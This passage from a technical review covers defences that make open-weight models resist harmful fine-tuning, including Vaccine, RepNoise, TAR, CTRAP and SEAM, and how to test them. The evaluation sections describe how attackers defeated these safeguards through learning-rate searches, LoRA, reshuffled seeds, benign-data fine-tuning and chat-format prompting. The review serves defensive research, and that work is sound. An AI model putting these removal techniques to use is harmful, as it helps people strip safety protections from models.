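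Better evidence comes from language models. *DETER* (2026) studies a method that suppresses a subject, here medicine, during pre-training. For the same loss of general performance, larger models needed more medical fine-tuning to recover. This makes the suggestion more plausible, although suppressing a subject during pre-training differs from adding protection to a finished model.

The largest classifier in either of the two original papers has 54 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to text, audio or other data. The reviewers who accepted their paper raised a similar concern about fine-tuning methods that had not been tested. Later researchers applied the same loop to language models, and Hossain and colleagues report that TAR simulates 64 fine-tuning steps with a variant of Adam.

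Both papers are limited by shared data. In each, the attacker trained on different examples from the same collection the defender had used. Henderson and colleagues leave related but different datasets for future work.

Deng and colleagues could have run such a test with the datasets they used, because CINIC extends CIFAR-10 with pictures from another collection and keeps the same ten classes. They could have protected a model against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on the added pictures, to see whether SOPHON blocks the task or only CIFAR-10's version of it. Instead, they treated the two datasets as separate restricted domains and protected a new model for each.

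In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to methods that need restricted data, because a developer can't foresee how people will use a published model. They instead train only a secret subset of the weights during pre-training, so that anyone who later fine-tunes the model without knowing the subset gets poorer results. This method needs no examples of harm, but it also hinders honest fine-tuning unless the developer shares the subset.

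## Other defences and the attacker each one assumes

SOPHON and MLAC simulate the attacker with short fine-tuning runs. Other defences treat the attack as a limited shift in the model's internal numbers, for example, or assume that the attacker needs information the defender can remove. These choices help determine which attacks a defence can withstand.

*A Few Steps Further* sorts fifteen defences for language models by what they do to an attack. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use self-destruction, which lets the model learn the behaviour but is meant to ruin its general abilities in the process.

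The study also groups the defences by the loss the defender minimises. Each loss builds on the one for ordinary safety training, L_align = L_s + L_c. L_s is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and L_c is high when it does badly on harmless tasks. The attacker tries to lower L_h, the loss on harmful answers.

| How the defence represents the attack | Loss the defender minimises | Examples |
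|---|---|---|
| A disturbance of limited size | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ) | Vaccine |
| Use of harmful information inside the model | L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| A short simulated attack that leads to weights θ′ | L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′) | TAR, CTRAP |
| Training steps that lower the harmful loss | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

Δ is the set of disturbances the defender prepares for. R_purge is high when the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, still carry useful information about harmful text. R penalises outcomes the defender does not want after the simulated attack, and L_couple links progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere. The other Greek letters weight the terms.

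The groups overlap. AntiDote, for example, trains a model against LoRA patches generated to undo its safeguards. The study's table lists AntiDote under limited disturbances, while the text discusses it under simulated attacks.

### A disturbance of limited size: Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) assume the attacker is a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a dataset containing some harmful examples, and the company runs ordinary fine-tuning on it. They found that this shifts the model's activations on the safety-training prompts, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. They suspected that the shift broke the model's refusals, so they trained the model to keep refusing while they disturbed its activations.

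If fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + V, the layer's output for an input x changes by Vx. The defender can't know V in advance, so Vaccine prepares for the worst shift of a fixed total size, ρ. Each training step has two passes:

1. Run the model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of all the layers.
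2. Add the disturbance ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖ to those outputs, compute the loss again, and update the weights to lower it.

A small disturbance ε raises the loss by about ε · g, where g is the gradient of the loss. For a given size of ε, the increase is largest when ε points in the same direction as g. At one setting, with disturbances along the gradient, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 49.0% of test prompts and was 93.6% accurate on the customer's own task. With random disturbances of one size, it gave harmful answers to 56.0% and was 73.8% accurate.

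In the main test, the customer fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 1,000 examples, mostly from a dataset of film reviews. The table shows how often the resulting model gave harmful answers.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine's advantage shrinks from 9.8 points when 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful to 3.4 points when 20% is. Huang and colleagues reply that large shares of harmful data are less common because the company can spot them more easily. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but someone with a private copy of the model can train on harmful data alone. The safeguard was also weak before the customer fine-tuned the model, which already gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the prompts.

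The defender can prepare for larger shifts by raising ρ, but this lowers accuracy on the customer's task. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2% and reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. An attacker who trains for longer or at a higher learning rate may still shift the activations by more than ρ, whatever value the defender picks.

Several later defences also prepare for limited disturbances. VAA disturbs the weights and emphasises the safety examples on which the model currently does worse. LoX strengthens the main directions of the change that safety training made to the weights, without further training.

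### Removing harmful information: RepNoise

Safety training often leaves harmful knowledge in a model and merely routes around it, so an attacker can recover it quickly. The defence in *Representation Noising*, called RepNoise, tries to remove the information. The assumed attacker has the weights and trains on harmful questions and answers. The defender minimises

ℓ_stability − β · ℓ_ascent + α · ℓ_noise

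The first term is the loss on harmless text, which should stay low. The second is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. The third measures, layer by layer, how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise.

The reason for using noise comes from information theory. Let X be a harmful question, Z the activations it produces and Y the answer. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the activations reveal about the question. Later layers work only with what earlier ones pass on, so

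I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

If every harmful question produced the same kind of noise, the activations would carry no information about the question, so I(X;Z) would be zero and the answer could not depend on the question. But this holds only for fixed weights. An attacker can retrain the early layers to recover what they discarded, because the question still contains it. The defence therefore depends on the attacker taking a long time to rebuild useful activations.

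In the original tests on Llama-2, training on 10,000 harmful examples raised an unprotected model's harmfulness from 0.05 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness rose to 0.12 with RepNoise and to 0.70 with RepNoise without the noise term in its loss, so that term accounted for nearly all of the protection.

The protection also had to change the model's early layers. When the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged during protection, the attack raised harmfulness to 0.73. Leaving layers 20 to 31 unchanged made almost no difference, and harmfulness was 0.13 after the attack. Leaving only the last layer unchanged gave 0.67, which does not fit this pattern.

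RepNoise had little effect on harmless use. The protected model scored about the same as the original on general benchmarks and learned five harmless text-generation tasks equally well. But harmless training could weaken the defence. An attack with 1,000 harmful examples raised the protected model's harmfulness score to 0.08, but to 0.27 if the model had first been trained on one of the harmless tasks. An attacker who starts from a version someone else has fine-tuned might therefore find the attack easier.

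The defence depends most heavily on the attacker's data resembling the defender's. It held when the researchers left five BeaverTails categories out of the data used to protect a model and then attacked with those categories, because the examples came from the same collection. It failed against HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions. A model protected with harmful questions and answers also remained vulnerable to training on toxic text. The researchers report that higher learning rates and more data can also defeat the defence. They add that it needs both a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt, which are expensive to collect.

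### A short simulated attack: TAR

TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapts the approach of MLAC and SOPHON to large language models. The assumed attacker has full access to the weights and a limited computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning.

The defender first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example by training the model to give useless output on a dangerous subject. In a second stage of 750 rounds, the defender simulates 64-step attacks and changes the starting weights so that the attacks work less well. A separate term keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to what they were at the start of the second stage.

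The choice of R, the penalty after the simulated attack, was crucial. When the team tried to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy loss, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising entropy worked better. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability, which is also the target of SOPHON's uniform-distribution loss. With entropy, the protected model eventually resisted the attack at all 64 steps.

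The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that indirectly measure knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing gets 25% right. The table shows the average accuracy after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, and how much the model's knowledge of other subjects declined.

| Restricted subject | Unprotected model | TAR after the attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, without and with TAR |
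|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

No earlier defence in the comparison kept average accuracy on biosecurity below 61% after the attacks. These were strong results in 2024, although later testers found both RepNoise and TAR much easier to defeat. Even in the original tests, the defence substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, by an average of 10.6 points.

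TAR was weaker against some attacks than these averages suggest. The team found that its resistance varied against LoRA and similar methods, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. The test was also not fully independent of the method, because the team had added some of the attacks after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR.

The team showed that a defender can patch particular weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks to the simulation, and expected later work to easily fix the remaining weaknesses. Patching helps only with attacks that the defender discovers before release.

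TAR did much less to protect refusals. Averaged across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the protected model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. The protected model's score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### The same simulation, used to cause collapse: CTRAP

A simulated attack can also serve a defender who wants the model to break. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing harmful knowledge is not enough, because a capable model can simply learn it again. They therefore try to make harmful training destroy the abilities that the model would use to learn. The defender minimises

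L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α · ∇L_h(θ))

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the model after one simulated step of harmful training, with step size α. L_collapse is low when that model answers ordinary conversation by repeating the word "error". The released model should therefore behave normally but start to collapse after one step of harmful training.

CTRAP assumes an attacker who uploads data to a fine-tuning service, although a developer could also apply it before publishing a model. Yi and colleagues gave the attacker 100 to 500 harmful examples. On Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, the share of harmful results averaged 39.4% without the defence and 5.2% with it. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well with the defence as without it.

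The protected model's score trended upward with more examples, which the average does not show. It stayed below 3% with up to 300 examples, then reached 7.2% with 400 and 11.3% with 500. The unprotected model reached 65.5% with 500, so the defence still made a large difference, but the tests stopped while the protected model's score was rising.

CTRAP is also sensitive to the size of the simulated step, α. In one set of tests with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% at α = 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.8% at 0.5. Yi and colleagues suggest that steps of the wrong size fail to imitate real attacks.

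Some of the evidence for the collapse is hard to interpret. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and treat this as a sign that the trap is working. But by their definition, a higher collapse loss means the model has become less likely to produce "error". Their sample answer is clearer evidence, because the attacked model begins a sentence and then repeats "error" until it stops.

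### Making harmful progress cost capability: SEAM

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tries to cause a similar collapse without simulating a run of fine-tuning. Let g_a be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks. An attacker who takes a small step against g_a changes the harmless loss as follows:

L_c(θ − η · g_a) ≈ L_c(θ) − η · (g_a · g_b)

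If the two gradients point in similar directions, g_a · g_b is positive and the model gets better at harmless tasks as well. If they point in opposite directions, it is negative and the model gets worse. SEAM trains the model to make the gradients point in opposite directions, using the loss

L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. L_ul raises the harmful loss in the released model, so the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage in taking them. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

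Lowering the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change when the weights change, which is the second-derivative information that SOPHON's shortcut drops. SEAM estimates it by moving the weights a small distance, recomputing the gradients and dividing their change by that distance. Wang and colleagues used a distance of 0.001, and found that distances of 0.01 and above, or as low as 0.000001, either damaged the released model or weakened the trap.

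This defence assumes an attacker who has the weights and can choose the learning rate, the optimizer, and whether to use LoRA. The defender needs about 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 harmless ones. In one test on Llama-2, the defender used seven categories of harm from BeaverTails and the attacker used the other seven. Capability is measured as average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
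|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The stronger attacks badly damaged the protected model and left it almost harmless. The weakest attack, at 2 × 10⁻⁵, succeeded by a standard Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its capability stays above 30%. They nevertheless present the whole test as a success for SEAM. After the weakest attack, the protected model was still less than half as harmful as the unprotected one.

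Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's general abilities largely intact, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. But SEAM can also work without collapse. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful, the protected model's capability hardly changed, and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model.

The formula for the harmless loss is reliable only for small steps from the released weights, and the gradients may not stay opposed once training has moved the model. The trap also works best on an attacker who follows only the harmful gradient, because some changes to the weights lower both losses unless the two gradients are exactly opposed.

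Wang and colleagues tried an attack that also rewarded performance on harmless tasks, and report that SEAM withstood it. They leave it to future research to test attacks designed to get around the trap by preserving the model's abilities. This is a large omission, since the attacker wants a harmful model that is still useful.

### Coupling through the training data: SDD

*SDD* describes a simpler way to link harmful training to a loss of general ability. The defender trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent text about something else. For example, it might explain how to make coffee when asked how to kill someone. An attacker must then make harmful answers more likely than these good but irrelevant ones. The researchers expect this to damage the model's ability to write good answers in general.

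They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified model that selects features of its input and applies a linear classifier to them. The theorem shows that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy under some conditions, such as when the original model has learned more features useful for general tasks than the attacker's ideal model has. It does not show that a real language model trained this way will meet those conditions.

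The theory also does not guarantee the intended result. An attacker needs to make the model less likely to answer a question about killing with instructions for making coffee. This need not make the model less likely to give those instructions when asked about coffee, because a language model can learn to treat the two questions differently.

SDD's threat model allows the attacker to use any data and any loss, but the argument for the defence assumes that the attacker trains on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. An attacker could add harmless prompts with good answers, which would directly train the model to keep its general abilities.

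### Image models

*Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) changes which parameters a model has. Pruning normally makes a network smaller and faster. The researchers asked whether it could also make a network hard to transfer to another domain while keeping it working in the original one. They first tried deleting the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits. Heavy pruning badly damaged accuracy on the digits, and light pruning sometimes made transfer easier, so they designed a more selective method.

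Hong and colleagues explain that the method uses labelled pictures from the restricted domain to bring the averages of different classes closer together and spread out the features within each class. This makes it harder for a classifier to tell the classes apart. The method also pushes the model's answers away from the correct labels.

The original evaluation included fine-tuning on the restricted domain but not on the original domain, although fine-tuning on the original domain has undone the protection of some other non-transferable models. An attacker who has the weights can also restore pruned connections, so a defender who relies on pruning should test whether the protection survives in a network of the original size.

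In *IMMA* (2023), Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh used simulated attacks to protect text-to-image models. Their method adapts a copy of the model to an unwanted concept, such as a particular artist's style, and changes the starting weights so that the adaptation produces poor pictures. The defender must know the concept and choose which adaptation methods to simulate. In *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (2024), they and Chiao-An Yang used a similar approach against an attacker who has only a few labelled pictures of each class.

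*Immunizing 3D Gaussian Generative Models Against Unauthorized Fine-Tuning via Attribute-Space Traps* (2026) extends these defences to models that generate three-dimensional objects. The detailed analyses of its defence, GaussLock, use LoRA attacks, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who updates every parameter.

### Locks and informed attackers

Genomic models learn patterns in DNA, much as language models learn patterns in text. Their developers often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but anyone can download these genomes and fine-tune a model on them. In *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this for the open genomic model Evo-1 by magnifying parts of its weight matrices, the technique behind SpecDef.

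This lock doesn't fit any of the four groups of losses because it doesn't train the model to meet a new objective. It relies on assumptions about the attacker's method and knowledge, and should stop someone who runs standard fine-tuning software without knowing how the lock works.

Karatzikos and colleagues tested this on three tasks involving human viruses. At the lock's stronger setting, full fine-tuning made the model significantly worse at predicting how dangerous a virus is and which hosts it infects. LoRA neither damaged the model nor improved its performance on the virus tasks. An attacker who understood the lock recovered the ability to predict how dangerous a virus is, but needed more compute to do so. Like SpecDef in language models, the lock may also hinder honest users, in this case biologists who want to adapt the model for harmless research.

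*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), another paper on locking, assumes a much more capable attacker. Within a fixed budget, the attacker can fine-tune the whole model, train replacements for individual parts, rewrite the weights without changing what the model computes, or combine these methods. This is closer to what a skilled person with the weights can do. The defender keeps some information secret and can use unlimited resources for protection, because the model only has to be protected once. A defender who adopts this threat model has to test the defence against rewriting and replacement, as well as against ordinary fine-tuning with different settings.

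The table compares what the main defences need and which attackers they leave out.

| Defence | What it changes | Data the defender needs | Attacker assumed | Outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | How well refusals survive shifts in activations | Harmful prompts with safe answers | A customer of a fine-tuning service with partly harmful data | Shifts larger than ρ; purely harmful data |
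| RepNoise | Activations on harmful text | Harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers | Someone with the weights and data like the defender's | Different harmful data; higher learning rates; more examples |
| TAR | The result of simulated attacks of 64 steps | Text on the restricted subject and harmless text | Someone with the weights and a limited computing budget | Methods and learning rates unlike those in the simulation |
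| CTRAP | The effect of one harmful step on general ability | Harmful answers, safe answers and ordinary conversation | A customer of a fine-tuning service | Steps unlike the simulated one; attacks that preserve ability |
| SEAM | The angle between harmful and harmless gradients | Harmful and harmless examples, plus refusals | Someone with the weights who trains to lower the harmful loss | Attacks designed to preserve ability; long runs that leave the starting region |
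| SDD | The model's answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with good, irrelevant answers | Someone with the weights who trains on harmful answers | Training that also rewards good answers to harmless prompts |
| Non-transferable pruning | Which connections remain | Labelled pictures from both domains | Someone who fine-tunes the pruned network | Restoring deleted connections; training on the original domain |
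| IMMA | The starting weights of an image generator | Pictures of the unwanted concept | Someone who uses a simulated adaptation method | Concepts and methods that the defender left out |
| Lock on Evo-1 | The scale of parts of the weight matrices | No harmful examples | Someone who uses standard fine-tuning | Someone who understands the lock |

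## Testing a protected model against fine-tuning it was not built for

Each defence makes assumptions about the attacker, so a developer needs to know what happens when those assumptions are wrong. This is hard to test because a weak defence can look strong if the attack is badly tuned, or if it is run only once and happens to fail. The steps below are meant to catch these errors.

| Step | Error it catches |
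|---|---|
| 1. Attack an unprotected copy of the model in the same way | Crediting the defence when the attack would have failed anyway |
| 2. Train a model from scratch on the attack data, where this is affordable | Overlooking that the attacker may not need the protected model |
| 3. Keep the attack data apart from the data that went into the defence | Mistaking resistance to particular examples for resistance to the task |
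| 4. Search over methods and settings | Mistaking a badly tuned attack for a strong defence |
| 5. Repeat the attack with new random seeds | Relying on a run that happened to go well for the defender |
| 6. Train for longer than the defence was built to withstand | Mistaking a delay for lasting protection |
| 7. Measure usefulness as well as harm, before, during and after the attack | Counting a broken model as dangerous, or as well protected |

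In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. They used the protected models released by the teams that developed the defenses, and checked their work with both teams. Small changes to the tests overturned the original conclusions.

### Comparison models

An attack that fails on an unprotected model can't show that a defence works. Rosati and colleagues used the Muon optimizer to restore knowledge of biological hazards that ELM had removed from a Llama model. At the lowest of their three learning rates, the model without their own defence was only 29% accurate after 765 steps, slightly better than guessing, so any defence tested only at that rate would have seemed to work. At the highest rate, the same model passed 60% accuracy after about 316 steps.

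*A Few Steps Further* compared every protected model with its unprotected original. It applied six defences to four language models and attacked each resulting model at three learning rates, then attacked the four original models at the same rates. This gave 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. The protected Llama-3.1 models' final harmfulness scores of about 0.52 could have been mistaken for partial protection without this comparison.

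Nguyen and colleagues compared TAR, RepNoise and their own defence, BECON, on Llama-2. Under the strongest attacks, all three protected models gave harmful answers to between 52% and 56% of the test prompts. The comparison has no figure for an unprotected model, so a reader can't tell whether the defences still had any effect against those attacks.

Training a small image classifier from scratch is affordable, but pre-training another Llama to test a defence would be too expensive. A partial substitute is a model whose developers filtered the restricted subject out of its pre-training data, since it has general skills but little knowledge of that subject. Rosati and colleagues included one, called Deep Ignorance, in their tests on biological hazards. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its accuracy was 47.6% after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% after about 126. If a model trained on very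 little text about a subject can reach that level in 126 steps, removing the knowledge from a finished model is unlikely to delay an attacker much longer. The comparison is rough, because Deep Ignorance has a different base model from the others in the test and started at 40.8% accuracy.

### Data the defence has not seen

In the test of Huang and colleagues' locked safety component, the attacker could train on examples that the provider had already used to set up the component. A defence can pass such a test by recognising those examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, the attacker's 9,000 examples, the examples for teaching refusals and the 1,000 prompts for scoring came from separate parts of BeaverTails. Separating the data this way can expose a defence that has only learned particular examples, but not one that works only on BeaverTails.

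Qi and colleagues tried fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. Training on 100 harmless questions and answers largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. They also trained the TAR model on text that the defence was not meant to affect, and it regained most of its accuracy on biological hazards. They argue that if a defence had removed the knowledge, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. The knowledge was probably still in both models, and the defences had only suppressed its use.

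A test that uses only harmful data would miss this weakness. In earlier work, members of the same team wrote or selected the harmless examples because such examples tend to weaken safeguards. An honest user is therefore less likely to undo RepNoise by accident. But a company that screens customers' data for harmful content would probably let these examples through.

### Searching over settings

The learning rate alone can determine whether a defence appears to work. Rosati and colleagues trained several protected versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on biological hazards, stopping each run when the model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. The table gives the average number of training steps over three random seeds.

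| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached in 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model's accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps, while the unprotected model passed 60% in 93. At five times that rate, the TAR model passed 60% in about 126 steps. That is still four times as many as the unprotected model needed at the higher rate, but it delays the attacker by only about 100 steps.

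The unprotected model started with higher accuracy, which could exaggerate the delay. But starting accuracy doesn't seem to matter much, since the ELM model started lowest and relearned almost as fast as the unprotected one.

Resistance also doesn't always decline steadily as the learning rate rises. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers 13.0% of the time at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 9.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 54.5% at 10⁻⁴. Someone who tested only the first two rates might have concluded that higher rates make the model safer.

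Hossain and colleagues automated the search, running 40 trials of each attack on each of the 21 models, 7,560 in total. These trials brought every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 while reducing its capability by no more than a tenth. Picking the highest of 40 scores favours lucky results, so these maximums may be slightly too high, but unprotected models went through the same search.

The search over attack methods also mattered. The most effective method, which combines harmful training examples with prompts designed to get around refusals, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that method would have underestimated the danger of the other seven.

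Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers, so faulty copies of the defences can't explain why they failed. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of these defences, including SDD, left average harmfulness after the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

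Most of these models are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Preliminary searches of 30 trials on larger models gave no sign that they resist harmful fine-tuning better. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, harmfulness reached 0.86 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The study focuses on defences that make a model refuse harmful requests, so its results may not apply to defences that keep knowledge of a subject out of the model.

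Even the choice of training software can change the result. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on RepNoise and TAR with a widely used training program from Hugging Face in place of each team's own code. With the same model, data and main settings, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

They also investigated why TAR sometimes withstood fine-tuning. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped, which they suspect damaged the model. A different learning-rate schedule avoided most of the jump, and the attack then recovered most of the model's accuracy every time. Investigating why an attack fails can reveal a weakness in far fewer trials than a blind search.

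Averaging results over many attacks can hide the ones that succeed. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, the main biosecurity result was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations of the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which both the TAR team and Qi and colleagues found got past the defence. Reporting the worst result alongside the average would have been more informative.

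### Repeating the attack

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance, mainly through the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise test kept the examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the same attacks five times each. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers reported accuracy close to random guessing after two of the attacks and about 45% after a third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, accuracy passed 60% at least once for all three, close to that of the original Llama model. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so both teams probably measured correctly but saw only one of several possible outcomes.

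A later version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* confirms the problem and traces it to a fault in the data-loading software, which replaced the chosen seeds with a default. In repeats of a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders, TAR held consistently for about 500 steps, after which the results varied more. The revised paper averages three runs for each attack and notes that even 500 steps is far more than the 64 that TAR had simulated. This is a reasonable argument for the method, but an average of three runs can still hide a successful attack.

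Chance can also affect how strong a defence turns out to be. An appendix to *Representation Noising* reports that with one random seed, RepNoise withstood three epochs of an attack, while with another, the same attack defeated it in one. The main paper uses a standard seed and does not report averages because the results varied so much. The appendix describes this variation as a limitation that makes good defences harder to find. A developer could build several protected models and release the most resistant, but would then need to test it again with new attacks, since it might have done best by luck.

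Rosati and colleagues found that some methods varied widely even across three seeds. GradDiff, a method for removing knowledge, resisted fine-tuning for an average of 223 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a reported spread of 248 steps either way. That average is of little use to a developer estimating how long a released model would resist.

A few failed runs cannot rule out an attack that works fairly often. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who sees five failures in a row can conclude with 95% confidence only that the attack works less than about 45% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

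### Training for longer

Nguyen and colleagues varied the length of the attack from 5 to 100 epochs. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for each defence.

| Epochs | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON looks like the best defence after 10 epochs and RepNoise after 20, but the three defences differ little after 100. Comparing them at only one of these points would have given a misleading ranking. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the final scores are similar because current defences share a limit.

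*A Few Steps Further* covers more defences and models. Each attack ran for 3,375 steps, or three epochs, and the researchers measured harm and capability at 21 points. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs with a defence, by an average of 0.372. In most of these runs, the rise came during the first epoch, after about as much training as the unprotected twin needed to become harmful. Many of the defences therefore did not delay the rise much.

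The exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, although part of this resistance may come from the damage the defence had already done to the model's abilities. VAA did worse on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241, so an attacker might prefer a copy saved earlier in the run. A developer considering VAA would have to test it on their own model.

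Each of these runs used a single random seed. A rise in all 72 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between two defences could be. The attacker also trained on the same 9,000 examples three times, so the study doesn't show what a larger dataset would do. The early checkpoints may overstate how much training an attacker needs, because the learning rate was still rising when the researchers saved them, and a shorter attack could raise the rate sooner.

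The fine-tuning also ran for only three epochs, and the researchers say they don't know whether VAA on Zephyr would hold for longer. A simple check from research on adversarial inputs is to double the length of the attack. If the longer attack does better, the original test was too short.

Results of this kind can still be useful if the claim states the limit. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

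Long tests are expensive, partly because someone has to score the model at every checkpoint. *A Few Steps Further* scored 2,016 checkpoints on 1,000 harmful prompts each, or about two million answers. That total includes attacks on four extra unprotected models. Combining this with a search of 40 settings and several seeds would cost far more. A tester with less money could use short runs to find promising settings, then repeat and extend the strongest few. They should also include some that did badly at first, because an attack that starts weakly can still succeed later.

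### Measuring usefulness and harm

Hossain and colleagues found that two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only some layers), also damage a model before anyone attacks it, as TAR does. On the Llama models, the two defences cut MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. They also gave very little protection, with average harmfulness still at least 0.70 after the malicious attacks.

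How a tester asks the questions can matter as much as the attack. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, the same as guessing, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. The standard test presents each question as plain text and takes the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama models normally use, and had GPT-4o or people pick out the answer from the full reply. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

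The TAR team found a flaw in their training data, cleaned the data and retrained the model, which removed this weakness. Qi and colleagues confirmed the improvement but found side effects. The retrained model was too sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused, and did worse than Llama on a wider range of ordinary tasks. A test that covers only hazardous knowledge and one general benchmark would miss all of these problems.

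Across Hossain and colleagues' attacks, increases in their main harmfulness score correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other safety tests, so a defence that did well on one test could do worse on another. *A Few Steps Further* measured capability with 600 questions that it had also used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. This could make those protected models look slightly more capable than they are.

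### Image classifiers

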